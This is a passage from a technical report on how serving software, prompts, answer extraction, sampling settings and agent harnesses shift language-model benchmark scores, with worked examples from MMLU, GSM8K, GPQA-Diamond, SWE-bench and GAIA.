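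Pape and colleagues also measured how much the serving software affects scores. They ran five models on four benchmarks with five serving programs and the reference, using the same weights, prompts and type of GPU. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The model scored 78.47% with the reference and 61.87% with Ollama, and its answers differed between the two on 27% of the questions.

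Most of that gap came from hidden defaults rather than rounding. Ollama added an extra token at the start of each prompt, even in a mode meant to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. It also penalised repeated tokens, which hurts step-by-step reasoning, and switching that off raised the score by 11.67 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap. A conformance test can catch faults like these, and users can correct them.

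The numerical differences were smaller and had no consistent direction. For example, turning off prefix caching in Ollama raised the same model's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.54 points, or seven questions out of 198. Such shifts rarely changed the models' ranking, because most scores were far apart. On GPQA-Diamond, though, Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points with the reference and trailed it by half a point with LMDeploy.

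Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, uses a partial conformance test. Anyone can serve its open-weight models, and its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that users need to be able to tell "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations". One of the checks, described on EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page, sends a vendor a fixed set of prompts and compares the resulting tool calls and reasons for stopping with those from Moonshot AI's own service. The prompts serve the same purpose as H.264's test streams, but the check compares behaviour and does not require identical probabilities.

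vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts what happened when an engineer ran this check on the model Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 requests, but vLLM produced only 218. The main fault was in the prompt, which lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. In addition, empty messages in the history turned into stray text, and vLLM's parser discarded calls whose labels were slightly off. After repairs to the prompt template, the count rose to about 1,000.

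The remaining gap shows a weakness in the reference. More than 300 of vLLM's calls still failed validation, partly because the model called tools the user had not offered. Moonshot AI's official service includes a component that prevents such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. The official service was therefore the model plus this component, so a vendor could run the weights faithfully and still fail to match the reference.

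Finding the cause of a mismatch is harder than in video, where many test streams isolate a single feature. The University of Washington's *Ekka* (2026) describes a tool that compares a faulty serving program with a trusted one and ranks the components most likely to be responsible. The two programs usually name and group their internal steps differently, so the tool must first work out which values correspond.

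Outsiders can't compute reference values for a closed model because they don't have its weights. They can for an open model, but passing a test against those values shows only that the serving software runs the model correctly. Whoever runs the benchmark still has to choose the prompts, tools and budget.

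## Fixing the prompt, the answer extraction and the sampling

In 2023, a difference in the prompt and the answer-extraction rule was enough to change which model came first on a public leaderboard. The benchmark was a multiple-choice test, which should be the easiest kind to run the same way twice. The model needs no tools, so the harness consists only of a prompt, a rule for extracting the answer and a few sampling settings.

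### Three versions of MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face ran it for its Open LLM Leaderboard with EleutherAI's evaluation library. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, then the top model on the leaderboard, scored well below the figure in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains why. LLaMA's developers had adapted MMLU's original code from Berkeley, while EleutherAI's library had its own version of the test. HELM, Stanford's evaluation library, had another. Hugging Face ran eight models through all three versions.

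Each version put five solved examples before the question. The Berkeley prompt began with a line naming the subject, such as US foreign policy, followed by the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". HELM's prompt added the label "Question:" and an extra space in the first line. EleutherAI's prompt also had the "Question:" label, but it left out the subject line and put the word "Choices:" above the options.

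The versions differed more in how they extracted the answer. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest, ignoring every other token. HELM let the model generate its most likely token and marked it right only if it was the correct letter. EleutherAI's library compared the probabilities of the four whole answers, each made up of its letter and text. A whole answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower. To adjust for this, the library could also divide the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens.

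In a made-up example, the correct answer is C, but the model's most likely next token is the word "Zygote", with a probability of 0.30. (Hugging Face used the same stray word in its explanation.) The four answers have these probabilities:

| Answer | Letter | Text, given the letter | Whole answer | Tokens | Logarithm per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 3 | −0.71 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.060 | 4 | −0.70 |
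| C (correct) | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 6 | −0.43 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 4 | −0.98 |

The Berkeley code picks C, the most likely of the four letters, and marks the model correct. HELM gets "Zygote" and marks it wrong. Comparing whole answers gives A, which is also wrong, but dividing each answer's score by its number of tokens gives C again.

Hugging Face's scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI library |
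|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B ranked third under the Berkeley code and HELM but first under EleutherAI's library. No fixed correction would convert the library's scores into the others, because LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower under the library while the three weakest models scored 6 to 10 points higher. The Berkeley code and HELM agreed to within 2.4 points, so stray words like "Zygote" were probably rare. The library differed from the other two in both the prompt and the rule for reading answers. The table doesn't show which difference changed the scores, but the library's comparison of whole answers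 is the likelier cause.

While Hugging Face was writing its post, contributors to EleutherAI's library changed its MMLU test to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. Hugging Face had also asked which version was best. Limiting a model to the four answer letters may help weak models too much, so the version with the highest average score may not be the fairest, even if it brings out the most ability.

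### Reruns and a written standard

The change made the leaderboard consistent with the original code, but developers continued to publish MMLU scores from their own set-ups. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Mai and Liang compared their own scores for 25 models with the developers' figures. They gave every model the same five examples per subject and had it generate an answer letter. They no longer used token probabilities because many companies' interfaces had stopped providing them.

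The largest gap was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1, and 18 of the 25 models were within 2 points of the published figure. All eight closed models scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open-weight models scored slightly higher. The closed models' developers may have chosen prompts that suited their models, or HELM's prompt may have suited those models badly. Claude 3, for example, tended to answer in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to reply with a single letter. The gaps reversed some close comparisons. Claude 2.1 led the open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B by 0.9 points in the developers' figures and trailed it by 4.3 on HELM.

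Mai and Liang also criticise Google for comparing Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04% with GPT-4's 86.4% when it launched the model. GPT-4's score came from the ordinary method with five examples, while Google tested Gemini Ultra with a more elaborate method, in which the model reasons before it answers. With the ordinary method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B were almost level on the Open LLM Leaderboard, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but scored 67.6% and 78.6% in Meta's documentation for Llama 3. Both sources used 25 examples but formatted the question differently. Meta showed the model lettered options and scored its choice of letter. The leaderboard used a cloze format, which shows only the question and compares how probable each answer text is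 as a continuation.

The choice between these formats matters most for the strongest and weakest models. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze. The weakest eight of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested scored close to chance with letters but above chance with cloze. Gu and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B-0424 through its training, and it began to answer MMLU questions by letter only after about 400 billion tokens. A similar difficulty with letters probably explains why the weakest models gained in 2023 when the software compared whole answers instead.

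OLMES is a written standard that specifies and explains these choices for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It runs each model in both formats and keeps the better score. Two scores in the same table may therefore come from different formats, but weak and strong models can appear on one scale. OLMES also fixes the exact prompt and five hand-picked examples per task, which cover the answer letters evenly. It requires a space before each option letter because many models encode a letter after a space differently from one at the start of a line.

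The cloze format needs a rule for answers of different lengths, and OLMES chooses one for each benchmark. For five of the ten it divides the logarithm of an answer's probability by its number of characters, and for two it makes no adjustment. For ARC-Challenge and two others it uses

ln [P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")]

which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. Without this correction, a rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" would lose to "bathtub" however well it fitted the question.

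OLMES has the same purpose as the common test conditions for video codecs, but its 2024 version covers a shrinking share of current practice. It applies to base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and it excludes tests where the model reasons in writing before answering.

### Wording or marking?

Several studies have found that trivial changes to a prompt can change scores a lot. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, and the gap between the best and the worst was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could put any of the models first by choosing the character.

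GPT-4o had an even wider range, from 78.59% with "@" to 32.97% with "?". That range overstates the risk, because few people would separate examples with question marks. GPT-4o's mean was 69.30% with a standard deviation of 8.80 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Su and colleagues found that a line break, the usual choice, works well, but they also saw low scores with "#" and "&", which someone might plausibly use.

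*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work with similar results. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for 39 tasks, and the ranking of 20 models changed with the paraphrase. In another study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45.48 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst. In *Promptception* (2025), Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan tried 61 types of prompt on models that also take images and found accuracy differences of up to 15%.

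Some of this sensitivity comes from the marking. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in twelve prompt templates and marked the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice tests compared the probabilities of the options. The other let the model write an answer and had a second model, the judge, decide whether it matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with the conventional method and 0.5 with the judge. For the four open models, using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if the models always finish in the same order, from 0.30 to 0.92.

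Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a fault of evaluation than of the models. Their data support this well for ARC-Challenge but less well for harder questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the rank correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Human markers also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, and gave the same verdict under all twelve templates for only 52% of the questions. The wording evidently changed many answers, even if the average score stayed steady.

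In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed a model's score by nearly 36 points by changing only the rule for extracting answers. Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, saved the replies, and applied three extraction rules to them. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after a marker that GSM8K uses for final answers gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up an intermediate result.

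One way to avoid extraction is to return to comparing answer probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for this because there is no text to misread and the result doesn't depend on temperature. But the software still has to look for the answer letter in the right place. Verma scored a model recorded as Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways, and three of them gave 75.2% to 77.2%. The fourth, which looked for the letter in the first token of the reply, gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. The model's chat format did not reliably put the letter there. Verma also compared scores from generated answers with scores from answer probabilities on two other models, and they differed by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. A method that works on one model can therefore fail on another without an error message.

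Many runners now combine rules with a judge. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a procedure that tries a series of text patterns, then has a small model, GPT-4o-mini, pick out the answer letter. The pattern's result is used only as a fallback. A judge may be unnecessary for mathematics, since Hua and colleagues found that a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

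### How much wording matters for current models

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, seem much less sensitive to wording. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The three prompts were a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert tutor with a method to follow, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. None of the six larger models' scores changed by more than 0.8 points. A prompt can do little to raise scores this close to the maximum, but the two small models, which scored around 60%, also changed by no more than 1.5 points.

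The small models' individual answers were much less steady than their scores. When Ku shuffled the order of the options, one model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 308 of the 1,037 questions (30%). Its score rose by only 0.8 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Ku attributes the changes to randomness in the model's answers, not to the new order.

Other recent results are similar. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test is small and reruns of a single set-up vary about as much. In *PILAPS* (2026), a test of how well models infer unstated meaning, scores averaged over eight models differed by 0.26 points across three plain prompt wordings, though larger changes in individual models could have cancelled out. Scores varied more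 with the exact wording when the prompts told the models how to reason.

Scores can still depend heavily on the prompt when the model is small or the prompt includes solved examples. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five MMLU examples in five different orders, and its score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children on cognitive tasks, an expert-style system prompt raised one vision model's score on visual puzzles by 12.7 points but lowered that of a smaller model from the same family by 20.3 points. This is an interaction in the sense defined earlier, and using one prompt for both models would not remove it.

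A change of wording is therefore unlikely to explain a five-point gap between two strong reasoning models on a test like Ku's, but it could easily explain one between two small models.

### Temperature and room to think

Temperature works by rescaling the token probabilities. If token i has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares them and rescales the results to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 1.

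Sampling temperature has little effect on the average score for most current models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, and neither of its two measures of recall changed by more than 0.77 points. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), a test of reasoning about code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.98% at temperature 0 and 67.98% at temperature 1.

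A model that is prone to repeating itself can be more sensitive to temperature. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to 2 bits each. The model scored 60.6% at temperature 0 and 65.0% at 0.6, where it got stuck in loops less often. A smaller model compressed the same way scored 16 to 17% at both temperatures.

A runner can also set a temperature that never takes effect. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for its reasoning models, and DeepSeek's accepts it for its reasoning model R1 but ignores it. The experiment's software specified temperature 0 on every call, but OpenAI's reasoning models ran at their default without raising an error.

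How much a model is allowed to think usually matters more. When Ku switched off the thinking phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, their scores on the 1,037 questions fell by 3.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. GPT-5's error rate nearly quadrupled, from 1.2% to 4.5%. Some providers get this setting wrong. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, the reasoning level was not passed on correctly, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high.

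The cap on the length of a reply can ruin a score altogether. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K without its thinking mode and changed only this cap:

| Cap, in tokens | Score | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

In a separate test, Verma raised the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, which changed seven of 1,319 answers but corrected none. A generous cap also adds little to the length of replies, since the average grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. But the right cap depends on the model and the test. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched on and a cap of 256, used all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, which some providers don't allow.

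### One answer, a vote or the best of k

If a model's answers are partly random, whoever runs the benchmark can ask each question several times and combine the answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a majority vote, in which the model works through the question several times at a temperature above 0 and the most common final answer counts. Taking the vote doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a user could do the same.

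Voting over several answers to each problem can raise a score considerably. According to Data Phoenix's *the recently launched grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, xAI presented Grok 3 as ahead of OpenAI's o3 on the 2025 edition of AIME, a US mathematics competition. The highest figure, 93.3%, came from a vote over 64 answers per problem. With one answer per problem, Grok 3 scored 77.3%.

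The gain from voting is much smaller near the top of the scale. In Ku's test, a vote over five answers added 0.4 to 1.7 points for the six larger models. When these models were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. GPT-5 gained the most, but its single-answer score was 98.8% in one of Ku's experiments and 97.3% in another, so its gain from voting was about as large as the difference between two runs.

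Pass@k is a more generous measure. It is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate it. The runner collects n answers to a question, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain only wrong ones. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all the questions.

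For example, suppose a model gives five answers and two are correct. There are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to choose two answers, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 70%. Using the 40% success rate instead gives 1 − 0.6² = 64%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and comes out too low on average.

The estimator assumes that the n answers are independent attempts at the same question. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a misuse in which n is the number of test cases that a single program has to pass. Those test cases don't show what the model would do on another attempt.

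An example from Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, shows how far apart the measures can be. A model has answered one question 20 times and got it right 8 times. The runner draws nine of the 20 answers at random:

| Rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One answer (pass@1) | 40% |
| Vote of nine, if all the wrong answers agree | 20.5% |
| Vote of nine, if all the wrong answers differ | 97.8% |
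| Any of nine correct (pass@9) | 99.9% |

If the 12 wrong answers agree, the correct answer needs five of the nine votes to win. If they all differ, it needs only two. A log that records only "right" or "wrong" doesn't show which case applies, so it is enough to compute pass@k but not the result of a vote. The runner should therefore save the answers themselves.

Pass@k is realistic only when somebody can recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. A programmer with a full set of tests can do this, but someone asking a question usually can't. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, an early programming model. It solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt, and for 77.5% at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests. When they instead picked the one of the 100 with the highest average log-probability per token, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%. The best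 temperature also depended on k. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied.

"Best of k" can mean either pass@k or the score of the answer that a selector chose, in which case the selector is part of the harness. Ku trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate its own reasoning and used the ratings to choose among five answers. On a 77-question test, this raised its score from 51.9% to 63.6%, while a majority vote reached 55.8%.

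Pass@k is close to meaningless on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@8 of 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%.

### Settings to fix and record

The person running a question-and-answer test can fix most of these settings before scoring begins. Verma recommends choosing the length cap on a separate set of questions, raising it until almost no replies are cut off and the score stops rising. The extraction rule also needs testing on replies that a person has marked, including some with several numbers or no clear answer. Saving the full replies takes few resources and lets someone else apply a different rule later without running the model again.

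| Setting | Fix before the run | Record with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Wording, solved examples and their order, each model's chat format | One complete prompt as the model received it |
| Reading the answer | Letter probabilities, answer-text probabilities with a length rule, or generated text | Where in the reply the software looked |
| Extraction | Exact rule, or the judge model with its version and prompt | Full replies and the number with no readable answer |
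| Sampling | Temperature and any other sampling limits | Whether the provider applied them |
| Thinking | On or off, and the reasoning level | Number of reasoning tokens, if the provider reports it |
| Length | Cap on each reply | Typical length and the share of replies cut off |
| Several answers | Number per question, and whether the score is an average, a vote, a selector's choice or pass@k | Every answer, and the rule for breaking ties |
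| Questions | Version of the benchmark and any sample taken from it | Number scored, and how failed requests counted |

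## Measuring how far the score moves when only the agent's harness changes

A question-and-answer test usually calls the model once per question. An agent may call it fifty times on one task, so a poorly designed harness can spoil the result at many points.

A tester can measure the harness's effect on the score by running several models in several harnesses and arranging the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each harness. Each row shows how one model's score changes with the harness, and each column shows how the models rank in the same harness.

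### Splitting the variance of a grid

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Every cell of the grid got two runs, with the same grader and a limit of 50 steps per task. Their minimal harness resends the whole history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarises older steps, retrieves the relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries after temporary failures. The full harness also has the model check its own work at each step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The scores, in per cent, were:

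| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's scores are 5.67 points below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above their mean, so the variance in its row is (32.11 + 2.78 + 53.78)/3 = 29.56. The other two rows have variances of 12.17 and 13.72, so the average harness variance is 18.48. The same calculation down the columns gives 1.72, 1.17 and 4.22, for an average model variance of 2.37. The average harness variance is 7.80 times the average model variance.

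These two averages overlap, because both include the interaction between model and harness. To separate them, we can write each score as a sum:

B(M, H) = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is the row mean minus the overall mean, the harness effect is the column mean minus the overall mean, and the interaction is whatever remains. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, the first three terms give 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06 = 63.23. The actual score was 65.5, so this pairing did about 2.3 points better than its two parts would suggest. Squaring each kind of effect and averaging over the nine cells splits the total variance exactly:

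19.04 = 0.56 (model) + 16.67 (harness) + 1.81 (interaction)

The harness accounts for 88% of the variance in this grid, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. Of the average model variance of 2.37, 1.81 comes from the interaction and 0.56 from the model alone. Without the interaction, the ratio of harness to model variance is about 30 instead of 7.80, so a quoted ratio means little unless its author says whether it includes the interaction.

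Zhang and colleagues also count ranking reversals. For each pair of models and each pair of harnesses, they check whether switching harnesses changes which model scores higher. It does in six of the nine comparisons.

They present the grid as support for their Binding Constraint Thesis, which holds that on long tasks, and among models of similar strength, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. They say that a grid of this kind would refute the thesis if its average model variance were larger than its average harness variance.

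### What the ratio of 7.80 depends on

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because they had almost the same score on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That choice fits a thesis about comparable models, but it also makes a small model variance very likely. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the average harness variance would still be 18.48, but the average model variance would rise to about 104, and the ratio of harness variance to model variance would fall from 7.80 to 0.18.

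The harnesses, by contrast, were meant to differ. Leaving out the minimal harness lowers the ratio to about 3.3. In the session logs, models in the minimal harness often found a plausible repair and then ran out of steps, so the step limit may also have widened the gap. EvalScope's set-up for similar tasks allows 250 steps, five times the limit here.

Counting the reversals overstates the evidence. Three of the six depend on a lead of 0.5 points, which is one trial in 200. GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by that much in the minimal harness, and Kimi led GPT-5.4 by that much in the improved one. Both pairs were tied in the first of the two runs. The other three reversals rest on leads of at least 2 points, and all come from GLM-5.1's 9-point jump in the full harness.

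The harness effect looks reliable for this set of tasks. Every model scored higher in each richer harness, the total gain was 8.5 to 13 points, and the two runs of each model and harness pairing never differed by more than one point. The grid is good evidence that careful engineering can add around ten points to a strong model's score, but not of how much harnesses matter relative to models in general, because that depends on which models and harnesses are included.

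### Larger grids with harnesses that people use

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with ten models on 274 office and software tasks. Each task has several parts that earn partial credit, and a model that breaks a safety rule gets zero for the task. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they used the harnesses as their makers supply them. They ran each combination of harness and model only once.

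For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. Two other models got their best scores in Goose, so it isn't a bad harness in general. Qwen's average over all harnesses is 12.2 points below the overall mean of 65.0, and Goose's average over all models is 2.5 points below it. If these two effects simply added, Qwen would score 50.3 in Goose. Its actual score was 24.4 points lower, and this difference is the interaction between model and harness.

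Part of the cause was that Qwen called tools that Goose doesn't have. In 261 sessions that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to unavailable tools, 68 of them to a file-reading tool like the one in OpenCode. Other models in Goose read text files through the command line instead. Those calls affected only 33 tasks, too few to explain the whole gap. In some other tasks, Qwen reached the right decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan.

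The same split of variance can be applied to their published scores, first for all ten models and then without the weakest:

| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 models | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| Yao and colleagues, 10 models | 27.3 | 5.9 | 19.9 |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 12.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Also without Gemma-4-31B | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The last row is the fairest test of the Binding Constraint Thesis, because the eight remaining models have similar averages, from 65.8 to 70.7. In that row, the average harness variance (4.3) is about equal to the average model variance (4.5). That agrees with the cautious wording of the thesis, that the harness is often comparable to the model, but not with a ratio anywhere near 7.80. Most of the harness effect in that row comes from one harness, Nanobot, whose average was about 3 points below the mean.

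The interaction in the last row is the largest of the three parts, but with one run per cell it includes chance variation. Yao and colleagues checked this by choosing the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and testing those choices on the rest. The average score changed by no more than 0.14 points compared with using one shared harness for every model. Most of the apparent matches between model and harness therefore did not carry over to new tasks, at least on this measure.

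They did carry over to some extent when only fully completed tasks counted. The share of tasks with full credit rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points when each model had its own harness. The gap between the best and worst harness was wider in full-credit rates than in average scores for five of the ten models, and narrower for the other five. A benchmark's grading rule thus affects how much the harness seems to matter. For example, GLM-5.3's average score was 1.7 points higher in OpenCode than in Codex (70.3 versus 68.6), but it earned full credit on 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex.

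*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) used more runs and fewer models. It tested general-purpose agents on 350 repair tasks in eight programming languages, with a common task prompt and an hour per task. The latest version of the paper covers seven harnesses and three models, with three runs for each pair. The largest gap between harnesses was 24.3 points, for Qwen 3.6-flash. With the newest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scores ranged from 71.5% to 81.7%. Hermes Agent was the best harness for all three models.

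The first version used a wider range of models, and in it the choice of model mattered slightly more than the choice of harness. Scores for nine models in one harness, OpenClaw, spanned 29.4 points. Scores across five harnesses spanned 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 12.5 with GLM 5.1.

The more expensive harness often did no better. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hermes Agent cost $36 for the 350 tasks and had the highest score, while ZeroClaw cost $99 and scored 76.1%. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost nearly three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks.

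### A pre-registered comparison on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions and an analysis plan before collecting data, whereas all the researchers above could look at their results before deciding what to emphasise. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require searching the web, reading files and combining facts. Starace tested five models on the 53 Level 1 questions and the 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts per question.

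The first of the three harnesses is ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the model plays three roles: a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then carries it out in a fresh session. Starace measured the gap between each model's best and worst harness, and predicted that it would reach at least 10 points for at least one model on Level 1 and be smaller for stronger models.

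The first prediction held, with a gap of more than 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The second failed on the harder questions. The gaps, in points, were:

| Model | Level 1, failed attempts left out | Level 2, failed attempts left out | Level 2, failed attempts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
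| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On Level 1, the gap shrinks steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest. On Level 2, the strongest has the largest gap, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% with the three roles. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the harness has the same effect on every model (p < 0.0001). GPT-5.5's gaps may be mostly chance, because random variation alone would produce some gap between the best and worst results.

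The 28-point gap for Opus is uncertain because some attempts are missing. Starace planned 6,255 attempts and completed 5,907, and the missing ones mainly involved Claude models in the two harnesses with planning. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. For Opus on Level 2, about a fifth of the attempts in those two harnesses failed. Counting them as wrong lowers the harnesses' scores for a fault in the service, while leaving them out could inflate the scores if questions that needed more web pages were harder and attempts at them were more likely to fail. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

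The harnesses also had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three the same set, but ReAct kept its original web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Tools are part of the harness, so a score difference they cause is still a harness effect, but it may come from the search tool rather than from planning or review. For Opus and Sonnet on Level 2, ReAct scored clearly lower than the other two harnesses, which did not clearly differ from each other. Haiku on Level 1 is better evidence that the structure of the loop matters, because the harness that writes its plan in advance scored clearly lower than both others, including the one with the same tools.

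Starace also departed from the plan by switching off the models' reasoning mode to limit costs. A model that reasons at length before acting might gain less from a harness that makes it plan, so the gaps may not apply to how people normally run these models.

Even informed guesses about which harness would help were unreliable. Starace expected advance planning to help with questions that come with documents, but it helped in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that benefit disappeared when failed attempts were excluded. Only 16 questions had documents, so the test could not have detected a small benefit.

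### Gaps between harnesses on public leaderboards

Leaderboards cover more models than these experiments, but with less control over what differs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes the project behind the Princeton site mentioned earlier. The team compared SWE-agent with a generalist harness they had built for several benchmarks. On the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-agent scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons with the same model and settings. On CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the harness specialised for that benchmark scored higher than the generalist one in 9 of 12. The generalist harness cost less in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

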